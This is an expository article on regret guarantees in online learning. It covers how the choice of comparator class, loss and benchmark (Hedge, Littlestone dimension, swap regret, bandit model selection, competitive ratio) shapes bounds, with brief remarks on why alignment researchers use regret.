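# How the choice of comparator class shapes regret guarantees for safe learning agents

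## What does it mean to do as well as the best policy in a class?

A regret guarantee is a theorem that limits how much worse a learner making a sequence of decisions can do, in total, than the best policy in some collection does on the same sequence of events. A policy is any rule for choosing what to do, and the collection is called the comparator class, also known as the "benchmark class" or "competitor class". The class can consist of three weather forecasters, or of all the programs that run within a given time limit. These theorems come from online learning, the part of machine learning in which a learner repeatedly acts, incurs a loss and gets feedback, with no separate training phase.

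A learner's total loss means little unless we know how hard the task was. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, addresses this with a guessing game. Each round, an opponent writes down a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the player's loss is the squared error. Suppose first that the opponent draws the numbers independently from one distribution. A player who knew the distribution would minimize expected loss by guessing its mean every round, and their average loss would be its variance. A player who doesn't know the distribution can then be judged by how much their loss exceeds that minimum. Orabona next drops the assumption about the distribution but still measures excess loss. The numbers may now follow any pattern, including one designed to make the player lose, and the player's total loss is compared with that of the best single guess chosen in hindsight. The difference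 is the regret.

Orabona traces the notion of regret to a 1951 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage, who disliked the word because it seemed to him "charged with emotion". In 1957 Hannan extended the idea from single decisions to repeated games and designed a randomised algorithm whose average regret shrinks to zero.

### The game, round by round

The standard setting has N experts and T rounds. An expert is any rule that recommends an action or a prediction each round. It need not be a person or perform well, so "always forecast rain" qualifies. Each round goes as follows.

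1. The learner gives each expert a probability, with the probabilities summing to 1.
2. The environment sets a loss between 0 and 1 for every expert, without knowing which expert the learner is about to draw.
3. The learner draws one expert at random according to the probabilities, follows its recommendation and suffers its loss.
4. The learner sees the losses of all N experts, including those it did not follow.

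Losses with known limits can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so assuming that range loses no generality. Step 4 is a more restrictive assumption. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who treats a patient and never finds out how the other treatments would have worked. The "bandit" version of the game covers such cases by showing the learner only the loss from its own choice, but its bounds are weaker.

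Regret after T rounds is a subtraction:

regret = (learner's total loss) − (smallest total loss of any single expert)

The comparator is therefore a single expert, chosen in hindsight and fixed for all rounds. Because the learner draws at random, theorems usually bound the expected regret, meaning the average over the learner's draws. Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that regret divided by T goes to zero. Many authors call this "no regret", which is slightly misleading because the total regret may still grow forever.

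The draw in step 3 is random because an environment that can predict the learner's pick can always put the loss there, which is a weakness of any deterministic rule. The obvious such rule is to follow the leader, that is, to pick whichever expert has lost least so far. Suppose there are two experts, and one loses half a unit in the first round while the other loses nothing. From then on, the environment gives a loss of 1 to whichever expert is ahead and 0 to the other. The lead changes every round, and a learner that follows the leader loses every round after the first. Over 10,000 rounds it loses about 10,000 units, while each expert loses about 5,000, so its regret grows linearly with the number of rounds.

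### Hedge

The Hedge algorithm fixes this. *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) developed it by extending Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm, which combines yes-or-no predictions, to any losses within a fixed range. The paper introduces Hedge with a gambler who is tired of losing on horse races and lets his friends bet for him. He splits his stake among them according to how well each is doing, and hopes to finish the season with nearly as much money as if he had given it all to the luckiest friend. Following one friend at random, with each friend's share of the stake as the probability of choosing him, gives the same result on average.

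Hedge starts by giving every expert a weight of 1. In each round, it follows an expert with probability equal to that expert's share of the total weight. It then observes the losses and multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where the learning rate η is a positive number the designer picks at the start.

So after any number of rounds, an expert's weight is e^(−η × its total loss so far). An expert with a bad record still has some weight, and can recover if the others do worse later. Freund and Schapire also allow unequal starting weights, for a designer with reason to favour certain experts.

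The proof that this works is short. It bounds the total weight of all the experts from above and below. Let W be the total weight after T rounds, H be Hedge's expected total loss, and M be the total loss of the best expert.

*From above.* The total weight starts at N. In each round it shrinks by a factor equal to the average of e^(−η × loss), taken over Hedge's own probabilities. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, puts that average at no more than e^(−ηh + η²/8), where h is Hedge's expected loss in that round. Multiplying the factors for all T rounds gives

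W ≤ N × e^(−ηH + η²T/8).

*From below.* All weights are positive, so the total is at least the weight of the best expert alone:

W ≥ e^(−ηM).

Put the two together, take logarithms and divide by η:

H − M ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The left side is the expected regret. On the right, a small η makes the first term large, because Hedge is slow to move its weight off bad experts; a large η inflates the second, because Hedge overreacts to single rounds. The two terms balance at η = √(8 ln N / T), and the bound becomes

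expected regret ≤ √((T ln N)/2).

*Notes for Lecture 11* explains that an adversary can make the algorithm lose a lot only by choosing losses that make even the best expert lose a lot.

With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, ln N is about 6.9 and the bound is about 186 units of loss, or 0.019 per round. The learning rate is about 0.074, so an expert that incurs the full loss in a round keeps 93% of its weight. With a million rounds, the total bound rises tenfold to about 1,860, but the bound per round falls to 0.0019. Freund and Schapire's original bound is looser, at about 379 for the first case. Seldin proves a version that gives about 372, then sets the sharper bound of 186 as an exercise.

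Hedge's bound can hardly be improved. In the standard argument, which Seldin gives, every loss of every expert is the toss of a fair coin. There is nothing to learn, so no algorithm can expect to lose less than T/2. But the comparator is whichever expert was luckiest, and out of 1,000 experts with 10,000 tosses each, the luckiest typically finishes about 160 units below 5,000. The learner therefore has a regret of about 160 against an expert with no skill. As N and T grow, the ratio between this unavoidable regret and Hedge's bound tends to 1.

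The best η depends on T, which a learner may not know in advance. A learning rate that falls over time, η = 2√(ln N / t) in round t, gives a regret bound of √(T ln N) for every T at once. In the example, the bound is about 263 units instead of 186, and regret is still sublinear.

### No model of the world

The proof does not depend on where the losses come from. They need not follow a distribution, and future losses need not resemble past ones. Standard machine learning guarantees, by contrast, assume that new data come from the same source as the training data, and Seldin points out that putting a system to use can easily break that assumption. For instance, network operators might predict congestion on a link from past data, but if they reroute traffic in response, the prediction goes wrong. Bayesian guarantees typically require a different assumption, realizability, which means that the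 true environment is among the hypotheses the learner considers.

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, took up regret mainly because they could not assume realizability. An agent is a small part of the world it acts in. It cannot exactly model everything around it, least of all other agents as complicated as itself, so any list of hypotheses it can handle almost certainly leaves out the truth. A theorem that assumes the true environment is on the list does not apply to such an agent. The Hedge theorem does, even if every expert on its list is wrong about everything. It requires only that losses stay within known limits and that the learner can follow any expert afresh in each round.

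### As good as the best, however bad the best is

A regret guarantee only measures the learner relative to the best policy in the class. Suppose three forecasters, A, B and C, say each day whether it will rain, and a wrong forecast has a loss of 1. With a learning rate of η = ln 2, about 0.69, Hedge halves a forecaster's weight after each mistake.

| Day | Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss of C | Hedge's probabilities for A, B, C | Hedge's expected loss |
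|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 4 | | 4.42 |

Hedge's expected regret is 0.42, well below the bound of 2.02 for this learning rate, so it has done fine by the theorem's standard. But its expected number of mistakes over the five days is more than four, compared with two and a half for tossing a coin.

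More rounds do not make up for poor experts. If the best of 1,000 experts is wrong 80% of the time over 10,000 rounds, the theorem guarantees only that the learner loses at most 8,186 units. With more rounds at that same 80%, the bound on the learner's error rate falls towards 80% but no lower. Low regret means that the learner does nearly as well as its best expert, which can still be badly.

### Three choices inside every regret theorem

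Anyone who states a regret bound must first choose which policies are in the class, what the loss measures, and what loss to assign to a comparator that never acted. These choices are sometimes left unstated.

The table already shows how much the choice of forecasters in the class matters. B was wrong every day, so if we add a fourth forecaster, D, who always says the opposite of B, D is right every day. On the same five days and with the same learning rate, adding D lowers Hedge's expected loss from 4.42 to 2.14. Nobody could have known in advance that D was worth including, and including every possible forecaster would increase the ln N term in the bound.

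The choice of loss affects both how small the regret can be and what counts as doing well. In the guessing game with squared errors, Orabona shows that a player who guesses the average of all past numbers has regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T, about 41 units after 10,000 rounds, even though every number between 0 and 1 is a comparator. Following the leader works there because the best guess in hindsight can move only a little from one round to the next, whereas in the two-expert game above the leader changed every round. The loss can also make a bad policy look good. If a spam filter's loss counts only the spam that reaches the inbox, a filter that blocks all mail has zero regret. Dividing the totals instead of subtracting them gives the competitive ratio, which is the worst-case ratio of the learner's total loss to that of a planner who knew the future.

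The choice of which loss to credit to the comparator is the easiest to overlook, because the simplest setting leaves only one option. An oblivious adversary fixes all its losses before the first round, so the loss the learner would have incurred by following A is the sum of A's column in the loss table. An adaptive adversary may set each round's losses based on the learner's past actions, so following A could have led to different losses from those in the table.

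Hedge's regret bound holds whether the adversary fixes the losses in advance or reacts to the learner. Freund and Schapire let the adversary see the learner's current probabilities, and their proof holds for whatever losses result. Regret means something different when the adversary reacts, though, because it compares the learner with fixed policies on the moves the adversary made in response to the learner. Suppose a learner plays a hundred rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who always plays whatever would have beaten the learner's previous throw. If the learner threw scissors in 80 rounds, the opponent threw rock about 80 times, and "always paper" would have won about 80 rounds against those recorded throws. But a learner who had actually thrown paper every time would have met scissors from the second round on and lost 99 times.

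Standard regret evaluates each comparator on the losses the adversary set while the learner was playing. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, call this a "peculiar situation", in which the adversary reacts to the moves the player actually made while the player somehow secretly makes others. Their alternative, policy regret, uses the loss each comparator would have suffered had it played from the start, and it is much harder to keep low.

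## What does it cost to compete with a larger class?

Adding forecaster D to the other three roughly halved Hedge's expected loss, but it also raised the ln N term in the regret bound, though only from ln 3 to ln 4. Enlarging a comparator class always pulls in these two directions: the best policy in the class can only improve, and the bound on regret grows. Per round, Hedge's guarantee is

learner's average loss ≤ best expert's average loss + √(ln N / (2T)).

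Suppose a designer can use either 10 experts, the best of which loses 0.30 a round, or a billion experts, the best of which loses 0.20.

| Rounds | Guaranteed average loss with 10 experts | Guaranteed average loss with a billion experts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 + 0.11 = 0.41 | 0.20 + 0.32 = 0.52 |
| 460 | 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35 | 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 + 0.01 = 0.31 | 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.23 |

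The small class has the better guarantee for about the first 460 rounds, and the large class has the better one after that. The large class has 100 million times as many experts, but its regret bound is three times as high because the bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of experts.

The regret bound grows slowly with the class size N, but a class can still be too large for the bound to be useful. The class of every possible sequence of yes/no forecasts over T days has 2^T members, one of which is right every day. Since ln N is then T ln 2, the regret bound is 0.59 per day however large T is, which is worse than the 0.5 mistakes per day expected from tossing a coin.

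However, ln N overstates how much regret a larger class adds when many of its experts are good. The proof of Hedge's bound used the best expert's weight as a lower bound on the total weight. If a fraction ε of the experts lose M or less, the total weight is at least εN × e^(−ηM), and ln N in the regret bound becomes ln(1/ε). So if one in a hundred of the billion experts loses at most 0.20 a round, this term falls from 20.7 to 4.6. Adding a copy of every expert to the class leaves the term unchanged. The best learning rate now depends on ε, which the designer doesn't know. *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge* (Freund, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with an algorithm that has no learning rate to set. Its bound holds for every ε at once, up to logarithmic factors and a start-up term that still depends on ln N.

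### Infinitely many experts

Hedge cannot give infinitely many experts equal weight, but it can start them with unequal weights that sum to at most 1. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) sets out this version, and the proof barely changes. The total weight now starts at no more than 1, and an expert with starting weight p and total loss M puts a floor of p × e^(−ηM) under it. Hence

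expected regret against that expert ≤ ln(1/p)/η + ηT/8.

Each comparator now has its own regret bound, which the designer sets by choosing the experts' initial weights before the game starts. A larger weight gives an expert a smaller bound, but the weights must sum to 1, so lowering the bound for some experts raises it for others.

A natural choice is to favour experts that are short to write down. Suppose every expert is a computer program, in a language where no program is the beginning of another. Then the designer can give a program of L bits the starting weight 2^(−L), and the weights sum to at most 1. The price ln(1/p) is L ln 2, and with the learning rate tuned to L the regret bound is

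√(T × L × ln 2 / 2).

For a thousand-bit program, the bound on average regret falls to 0.01 after about 3.5 million rounds. For a million-bit program, this takes about 3.5 billion rounds, or 110 years at one round per second. Even if the million-bit program never makes a mistake, the bound is no better than random guessing on yes/no questions for the first 1.4 million rounds.

These figures assume a learning rate tuned to the right L, but the learner doesn't know in advance which program will be best. Lu (2023), in *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?*, draws on two bounds by Hutter and Poland for a relative of Hedge that adds random noise to each expert's record and follows the expert that then looks best. Let k be ln(1/p). With a simple learning rate of 1/√t, the regret bound is (k + 2)√T, and the million-bit program needs almost 5 quadrillion rounds. A hierarchical version has a bound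 of about 2√(2kT), which reduces that to 55 billion rounds, 16 times as many as with perfect tuning. The method in *Second-order Quantile Methods for Experts and Combinatorial Games* (2015) spreads weight over learning rates as well as experts, and the extra factor in its bound grows so slowly that it is nearly constant.

The learner's average regret against any given program eventually becomes small, but no single number of rounds is enough for all programs. So the learner is "as good as any short program" only if "short" means short compared with the length of the game. After 10,000 rounds, even with perfect tuning, the bound guarantees an average regret of 0.05 or less only against programs of up to 72 bits, the length of nine characters of text. Which policies fit into 72 bits depends on the programming language.

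### Yes/no rules and the Littlestone dimension

The number of experts also doesn't reflect how similar they are. In a class of yes/no rules, each rule assigns yes or no to every possible input, such as a barometer reading. Each round brings one input, and a wrong answer has a loss of 1. A learner can have low regret against some infinite classes of this kind, even when it treats all their members equally.

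In 1988, Nick Littlestone identified the quantity that determines how hard a class is to compete with. In each round, an adversary presents an input, hears the learner's yes or no answer and declares it wrong. The adversary may do this only while some rule in the class matches every answer it has declared correct. The Littlestone dimension of the class, d, is the largest number of mistakes the adversary can be sure of forcing. Formally, it is the depth of the deepest full binary tree with an input at each branching point, such that every path of yes and no answers from the root to a leaf matches some rule in the class. If such trees can be arbitrarily deep, the dimension is infinite.

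Littlestone also gave an algorithm that never makes more than d mistakes when some rule in the class is perfect. The learner keeps a list of the rules that have been right so far. For each new input, it computes the dimension of the rules on the list that output "yes" and of those that output "no", and gives the answer whose group has the larger dimension. Each mistake lowers the list's dimension by at least one. If it didn't, both groups would have the same dimension as the whole list, and joining their two trees under the current input would make a tree one level deeper than the list's dimension allows.

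The value d is the exact number of mistakes only for deterministic learners and only when a perfect rule exists, as *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) stresses. *Agnostic Online Learning* (Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, 2009) points out that randomising can at best halve this number. It then drops the assumption of a perfect rule and bounds the regret by turning Littlestone's algorithm into a finite set of experts. In Lu's simplified version, each expert runs the algorithm but updates its list of surviving rules only on a chosen set of at most d rounds. For every rule in the class, one of these experts makes at most d more mistakes than the rule does. There are roughly T^d ways to choose the rounds, so ln N is about d ln T and the regret bound is about √(dT ln T / 2). For an infinite class of dimension 10, the bound is about 680 mistakes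 over 10,000 rounds, the same as for 10^40 unrelated experts.

*Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) removed the ln T and showed that the best achievable regret is of order √(dT). If the Littlestone dimension d is infinite, sublinear regret is impossible. In Lu's argument, the adversary follows a random path down a tree of depth T. The learner can then only guess each answer and makes T/2 mistakes on average, while some rule in the class makes none. A class of yes/no rules is therefore online learnable, meaning that one sublinear regret bound covers the whole class, exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite.

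Some very simple classes fail this condition. One example is the class of threshold rules on the interval from 0 to 1, where each rule outputs "yes" when the input is at least some number a. The adversary first presents the input ½. If the learner predicts "yes", the adversary declares "no", which leaves the thresholds above ½, and presents ¾ next. If the learner predicts "no", the adversary declares "yes" and presents ¼. Each mistake halves the interval of remaining thresholds but never empties it, so the adversary can force mistakes forever.

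*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) traces the problem to the adversary's unlimited precision, since each new input takes one more bit to write down. If the thresholds lie on a finite grid, the halving eventually stops. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) uses this halving argument to find the exact dimension, which is only 19 for a million thresholds.

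Thresholds are also easy to learn if the inputs come independently from one distribution. Difficulty is then measured by the VC dimension, which *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) notes is 1 for thresholds. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) cites a result by Haghtalab and colleagues for an intermediate case, in which the adversary chooses only a distribution for each input and may not concentrate it too heavily on any small region. Finite VC dimension is still enough for sublinear regret in that case. Thresholds become unlearnable when the adversary can choose each input exactly and so keep closing in on the boundary.

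With suitable starting weights, a learner can have regret guarantees for some classes of infinite dimension, but the bound then depends on the comparator. Lu considers any class that splits into a list of subclasses, each with finite Littlestone dimension. Against a rule in the nth subclass, with dimension d_n, the regret is at most of order (√d_n + ln n)√T, up to logarithmic factors. Thresholds at fractions qualify, because we can list all the fractions and put each in its own subclass. The adversary can still use halving, but the fractions that survive T rounds can take about T bits to write, so the ln n term in their bound can grow with T. Thresholds at all real numbers cannot be listed, and Lu proves that no learner can then guarantee regret of order T^0.99, even with a different constant for each rule.

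### Switching and swapping

The designer can also enlarge a class without adding actions or experts, by letting comparators combine the existing ones in richer ways. For example, a switching comparator follows one expert for a while, then another, changing experts at most S times over the game. This is useful when different experts are good at different times.

Counting the possible comparators shows how much a larger class raises the regret bound. With 10 experts, 10,000 rounds and up to 10 switches, there are about e^101 possible sequences, so Hedge's bound rises from 107 for a single fixed expert to 712. Per round, that is 0.07 instead of 0.01, so competing with switching sequences improves the guarantee only if the best sequence beats the best single expert by more than 0.06 a round. For up to S switches in T rounds, the regret is about √((S + 1)T), up to logarithmic factors. *Efficient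 Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) obtains this when the learner knows a limit on the number of switches in advance. When the learner doesn't, the paper's method has a bound of about (S + 1)√T. If comparators may switch every round, there are N^T sequences of N experts, and the bound is again linear in T.

Swap regret uses comparators that edit the learner's own history. A swap function names a replacement for each action, and the comparator makes that replacement everywhere the learner took the action. For example, a commuter takes the bus on 50 dry days and drives on 50 wet ones, with these losses per day:

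| | Bus | Car | Bike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Wet day | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The commuter's total loss is 50. Cycling every day would also have lost 50, and each of the other two fixed choices would have lost 75, so the ordinary regret is zero. But if the commuter had cycled on every day they took the bus, and still driven on the others, the loss would have been 25, so the swap regret is 25. The swap lowers the loss because the commuter's own choices already separate dry days from wet ones.

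With n actions there are N = n^n swap functions, and a learner can treat each as an expert. A swap function's recommendation depends on the learner's own probabilities, so the learner has to find probabilities that the weighted mixture of all the swaps leaves unchanged. Hedge's bound then applies with ln N = n ln n. With 1,000 actions, reducing average regret to 0.1 takes about 345 rounds for ordinary regret and about 345,000 for swap regret.

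Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, found a method that needs far fewer rounds when there are many actions. However, as *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration* (2025) explains, the number of rounds is exponential in 1/ε, where ε is the average regret the learner wants to reach. Lower bounds show that when the actions have no structure to exploit, the number of rounds must be roughly either polynomial in the number of actions or exponential in 1/ε.

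### Paying only for the class that was needed

A designer who doesn't know whether 10 experts are enough would like the small class's regret bound if the best policy is in it, and sublinear regret against the large class if it isn't. When the learner sees every expert's loss, the designer can satisfy both aims by splitting half of the starting weight evenly among the 10 experts and the other half evenly among the billion. For an expert with starting weight p, the regret bound depends on ln(1/p). This term rises from 2.3 to 3.0 for each of the 10 and from 20.7 to 21.4 for each of the others. A method that needs no tuning to a particular expert can then come close to both bounds. *Model selection for contextual bandits* (2019) describes such guarantees as well known for this kind of feedback.

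These guarantees are much harder to get with bandit feedback, where the learner sees only the loss of its own choice. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a context each round, such as a patient's test results, before it picks one of K actions. Policies map contexts to actions. For a single class of N policies, the standard algorithm, Exp4, has regret of order √(KT ln N) over T rounds. In *Open Problem*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and Luo (2020) asked whether one algorithm could handle a nested sequence of classes, with regret against each class that depends only on that class's size and is sublinear whenever the class is learnable on its own.

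Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, proved that there is no such algorithm. Their central example has three actions. Action 3 always loses ½ − Δ/4, where Δ is a small number. The small class contains one policy, which always takes action 3. The large class adds k policies, each of which chooses between actions 1 and 2 according to its own random bit in the context. In one world, all k of these policies lose ½ on average. In each of k other worlds, exactly one of them loses only ½ − Δ/2.

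The losses of actions 1 and 2 always sum to 1, so taking either reveals how all k policies would have done, while taking action 3 reveals nothing. To find out whether a good policy exists, the learner has to try actions 1 and 2 about (ln k)/Δ² times. If no good policy exists, each try adds Δ/4 more loss than action 3 would. A learner that guarantees regret of at most C√T against the small class can therefore make only about C√T/Δ tries. An adversary can set Δ to around (ln k)/(C√T), which leaves the learner with slightly too few tries. When a good policy does exist, the learner can then fail to find it, and its regret against the large class is of order ΔT, which is ((ln k)/C)√T.

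For a million rounds and a large class of e^1000 policies, the trade-off looks like this, leaving out constants:

| C | Regret against the small class | Regret against the large class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 32 | 32,000 | 32,000 |

A learner that competes only with the large class would have regret of about 32,000, so the large class is learnable. But a learner that keeps its regret against the small class to 1,000 can lose to the large class in almost every round. Marinov and Zimmert also give an algorithm that reaches any chosen point on this tradeoff curve, up to logarithmic factors.

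The scope of the lower bound depends on the environment. When contexts and losses are drawn at random from fixed distributions, as in the example, Marinov and Zimmert prove the full trade-off for algorithms that, like Exp4, decide which policy to follow before they see the context. For algorithms without that restriction, they show only that none can meet the open problem's requirement in every such environment. Against an adaptive adversary, the trade-off holds for every algorithm, up to a logarithmic factor in the number of actions. The proof for this case uses switching comparators. One action is always fairly good, and in each phase a different action is slightly better. The adversary ends the phase as soon as the learner has experimented enough to find the better action, so the learner incurs extra loss while searching and never gets to use what it found.

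These results are about arbitrary policy classes, and regret can be lower for classes with more structure. *Best of Both Worlds Model Selection* (Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile, 2022) studies actions described by lists of numbers, where the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers and only the first d of them matter. The learner isn't given d, but its regret is √T times a polynomial in d, up to logarithmic factors, however long the full lists are. When rewards are random and the best policy beats all others by a fixed margin, a learner can aim for regret that grows only like ln T. The paper shows that this regret must generally scale with the complexity of the largest class, even if the best policy is in the smallest.

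## Should the benchmark be a difference or a ratio?

Every bound so far takes the comparator's loss and adds something to it. Competitive analysis, a separate tradition in computer science, multiplies instead. It also uses a much stronger comparator: a planner who knows the whole future before the first round and can take a different action in every round. The competitive ratio of a learner is the largest value that

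(learner's total cost) / (planner's total cost)

can take over all possible futures. With a ratio of 2, the learner never pays more than twice what perfect foresight would have paid. Many authors also allow the learner a fixed extra cost that doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

### Renting or buying skis

The standard example is a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10, and who doesn't know how long the season will last. A planner who knows the season's length rents if it is shorter than 10 days and otherwise buys on the first day, paying the season's length or 10, whichever is smaller. The skier, who doesn't know, can rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. If the season ends by day 9, the skier pays the same as the planner. If it lasts longer, the skier pays 9 + 10 = 19 and the planner pays 10, so the ratio is 1.9.

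No other buying day does as well. Whichever day the skier picks, the worst season is one that ends on that day.

| Buying day | Skier's cost | Planner's cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 14 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 18 | 9 | 2 |
| 10 | 19 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 15 | 24 | 10 | 2.4 |

The day-10 rule needs no forecast, but it doesn't learn from past seasons. Suppose the skier faces 100 seasons and each lasts 30 days. The rule costs 1,900 in total, while buying on the first day of each season would have cost 1,000. Its regret stays at 9 per season, whereas a learner running Hedge over the possible buying days would bring its average regret towards zero. Harada, Kawase and Sumita (2025) point out in *Online Algorithms for Repeated Optimal Stopping* that a fixed rule with a good ratio can be too cautious when the same problem keeps coming back.

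### Two separate choices

Regret gives a tighter bound than the competitive ratio, but the ratio uses a stronger baseline (Goel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022, *Best of Both Worlds in Online Control*). Sublinear regret brings the learner's average loss down to the comparator's over time, while a ratio of 2 allows the learner twice the loss of the ratio's baseline, the planner, however long the game lasts. The planner is a stronger baseline because it can change its action every round, which the usual regret comparator can't do.

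The choice of comparator and the choice of arithmetic are independent, so there are four combinations.

| | Best policy in a class | Planner with foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | Regret | Additive shortfall from the planner |
| Ratio | α-regret | Competitive ratio |

*Optimal Online Learning in Bilateral Trade Through Interest* (2026) uses α-regret, which multiplies the learner's gains by a constant α before comparing them with those of the best pricing scheme in a class.

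The top right combination can lead to quite different behaviour from the competitive ratio, as *Additively Competitive Secretaries* (Mahdian, Mao and colleagues, 2026) shows. In the secretary problem, a company meets candidates in random order and must accept or reject each on the spot. The classic rule passes over the first 37% and then hires the first candidate who beats all of them. It secures at least 37% of the best candidate's value on average, which is the best possible ratio. But if values lie between 0 and 1, its average shortfall from the best candidate's value can reach 0.632, when one candidate is worth 1 and the rest almost nothing. Mahdian and colleagues add a minimum standard that falls over time, which reduces the shortfall to at most 0.190. When every candidate is worth very little, their rule usually hires nobody, so the ratio is terrible but the shortfall is tiny. They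 argue that differences make more sense for money, and that shortfalls from many independent decisions can be added up.

A planner with foresight is also a strange comparator if the future depends on the learner. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation Against an Adaptive Adversary* (2026), a firm has one item to sell and first gets an offer of, say, 0.01. The next offer is 1 if the firm accepts and 0 if it refuses. Accepting is the best the firm can do, yet it earns only 1% of what the planner would have earned from the same two offers, 0.01 and 1.

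### When changing course has a price

In the experts game, no learner can have a finite competitive ratio. Suppose a fair coin decides each round which of two experts loses 1 while the other loses nothing. The learner's expected loss is half the number of rounds, while a planner who switches experts at the right times loses nothing.

Competitive analysis therefore usually studies a different setting, in which the learner sees each round's costs before it acts but incurs an extra cost whenever it changes its action. Always choosing the action with the lowest cost that round may then lead to too much switching, but switching too rarely may miss large savings. For example, a data centre can see the current demand, but turning servers on and off is expensive. Regret can also be used in this setting, with the best single fixed action as the comparator.

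Known algorithms did well on regret or on competitive ratio, but not both. Andrew, Barman and colleagues note in *A Tale of Two Metrics* (2015) that online gradient descent, which takes a small step each round in the direction that would have reduced the previous round's loss, has regret of order √T even with a penalty for movement. Its competitive ratio is unbounded. Lazy Capacity Provisioning, an algorithm for data centres, has a competitive ratio of 3 but linear regret.

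### The incompatibility theorem

Andrew and colleagues then proved that no algorithm, deterministic or randomised, can have both sublinear regret and a constant competitive ratio, even with linear costs in one dimension. The theorem has three versions, which differ in when the learner sees the costs.

In the first version, each measure keeps its usual timing. Regret counts the cost at the position the learner held before it saw the round's cost, while the ratio counts the cost at the position it moved to afterwards. The learner chooses a position x between 0 and 1, and the cost of moving is the distance moved. The round's cost is 20x in odd rounds and 20(1 − x) in even rounds.

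1. Any position costs a total of 20 over two consecutive rounds, because the two cost functions are mirror images.
2. The ratio scores each position against the cost the learner has just seen, and regret scores the same position against the next one. So the learner's average costs under the two measures add up to 20 per round, before any charge for movement.
3. Standing still at ½ costs 10 per round. A learner with sublinear regret must therefore average about 10 or less under the regret timing, which leaves about 10 or more under the ratio timing.
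4. A planner who moves to the free end every round pays only 1 per round, for the movement. The ratio is therefore at least about 10.

Replacing 20 with 200 raises the ratio to 100, and larger values raise it without limit. The costs follow a fixed pattern, and the argument holds even for a learner who knows that pattern, because a position that suits one round is wrong for the next.

In the second version, the learner must act before seeing the cost, whether it is measured by regret or by ratio. The adversary can always put the cost on the side the learner favours, so no learner can achieve a constant ratio, whatever its regret.

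The third version is the most interesting because, under both measures, the learner sees the cost before acting and movement adds to its total cost. The cost at position x is either x/2 or (1 − x)/2. The adversary starts with (1 − x)/2, which makes position 0 the worst choice. If the learner moves towards 1, the adversary soon switches to x/2 and the move is wasted. If the learner stays near 0, the adversary keeps the same cost until moving would clearly have lowered the learner's total. The proof repeats this over many segments of time, but it covers only learners whose regret is non-negative in every segment, not those that beat the fixed comparator in some segments and use those gains to offset losses in others.

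*Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that, on these same cost functions, has both a ratio of 4, up to an additive constant, and sublinear regret. The third version is therefore false as worded, but the first two still hold.

For one-dimensional games, Andrew and colleagues also give an algorithm that trades regret against the ratio under the usual, mismatched timing. For any θ of at least 1, it has a ratio of 1 + θ and, over T rounds, regret of order T/θ or θ, whichever is larger. Over 10,000 rounds, setting θ to 10 gives a ratio of 11 and regret of order 1,000, while setting it to 100 gives a ratio of 101 and regret of order 100.

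### One algorithm for both measures

When the timing matches, the two measures can be connected by including an algorithm with a good ratio in the comparator class. If that algorithm's cost is never more than twice the planner's, a low-regret learner's cost is at most twice the planner's plus the regret. Goel and colleagues apply this to linear control, where a controller keeps a system such as an aircraft on target despite unpredictable disturbances. They prove that a class of simple controllers contains a close approximation to the controller with the best possible ratio. Existing algorithms with low regret against that class therefore also achieve the best ratio, up to an additive term that grows sublinearly.

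Daniely and Mansour (2019), in *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization*, reduce this additive term to a constant. Their result covers any game with N states, a cost for moving between them, and costs that the learner sees before it moves. Take any algorithm for such a game with competitive ratio c. Their method turns it into one that still has ratio c, and whose regret on every interval of rounds is of order

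D√(L ln T) + √((D + 1) L ln(NT)),

where L is the length of the interval and D is the largest cost of a single move. The comparator is the best fixed state for that particular interval. With 1,000 states, D = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the expression is about 871 for the whole game and 275 for any 1,000 consecutive rounds, leaving out a constant factor. Because the method preserves whatever ratio it starts with, it can match the best known ratio for any such game.

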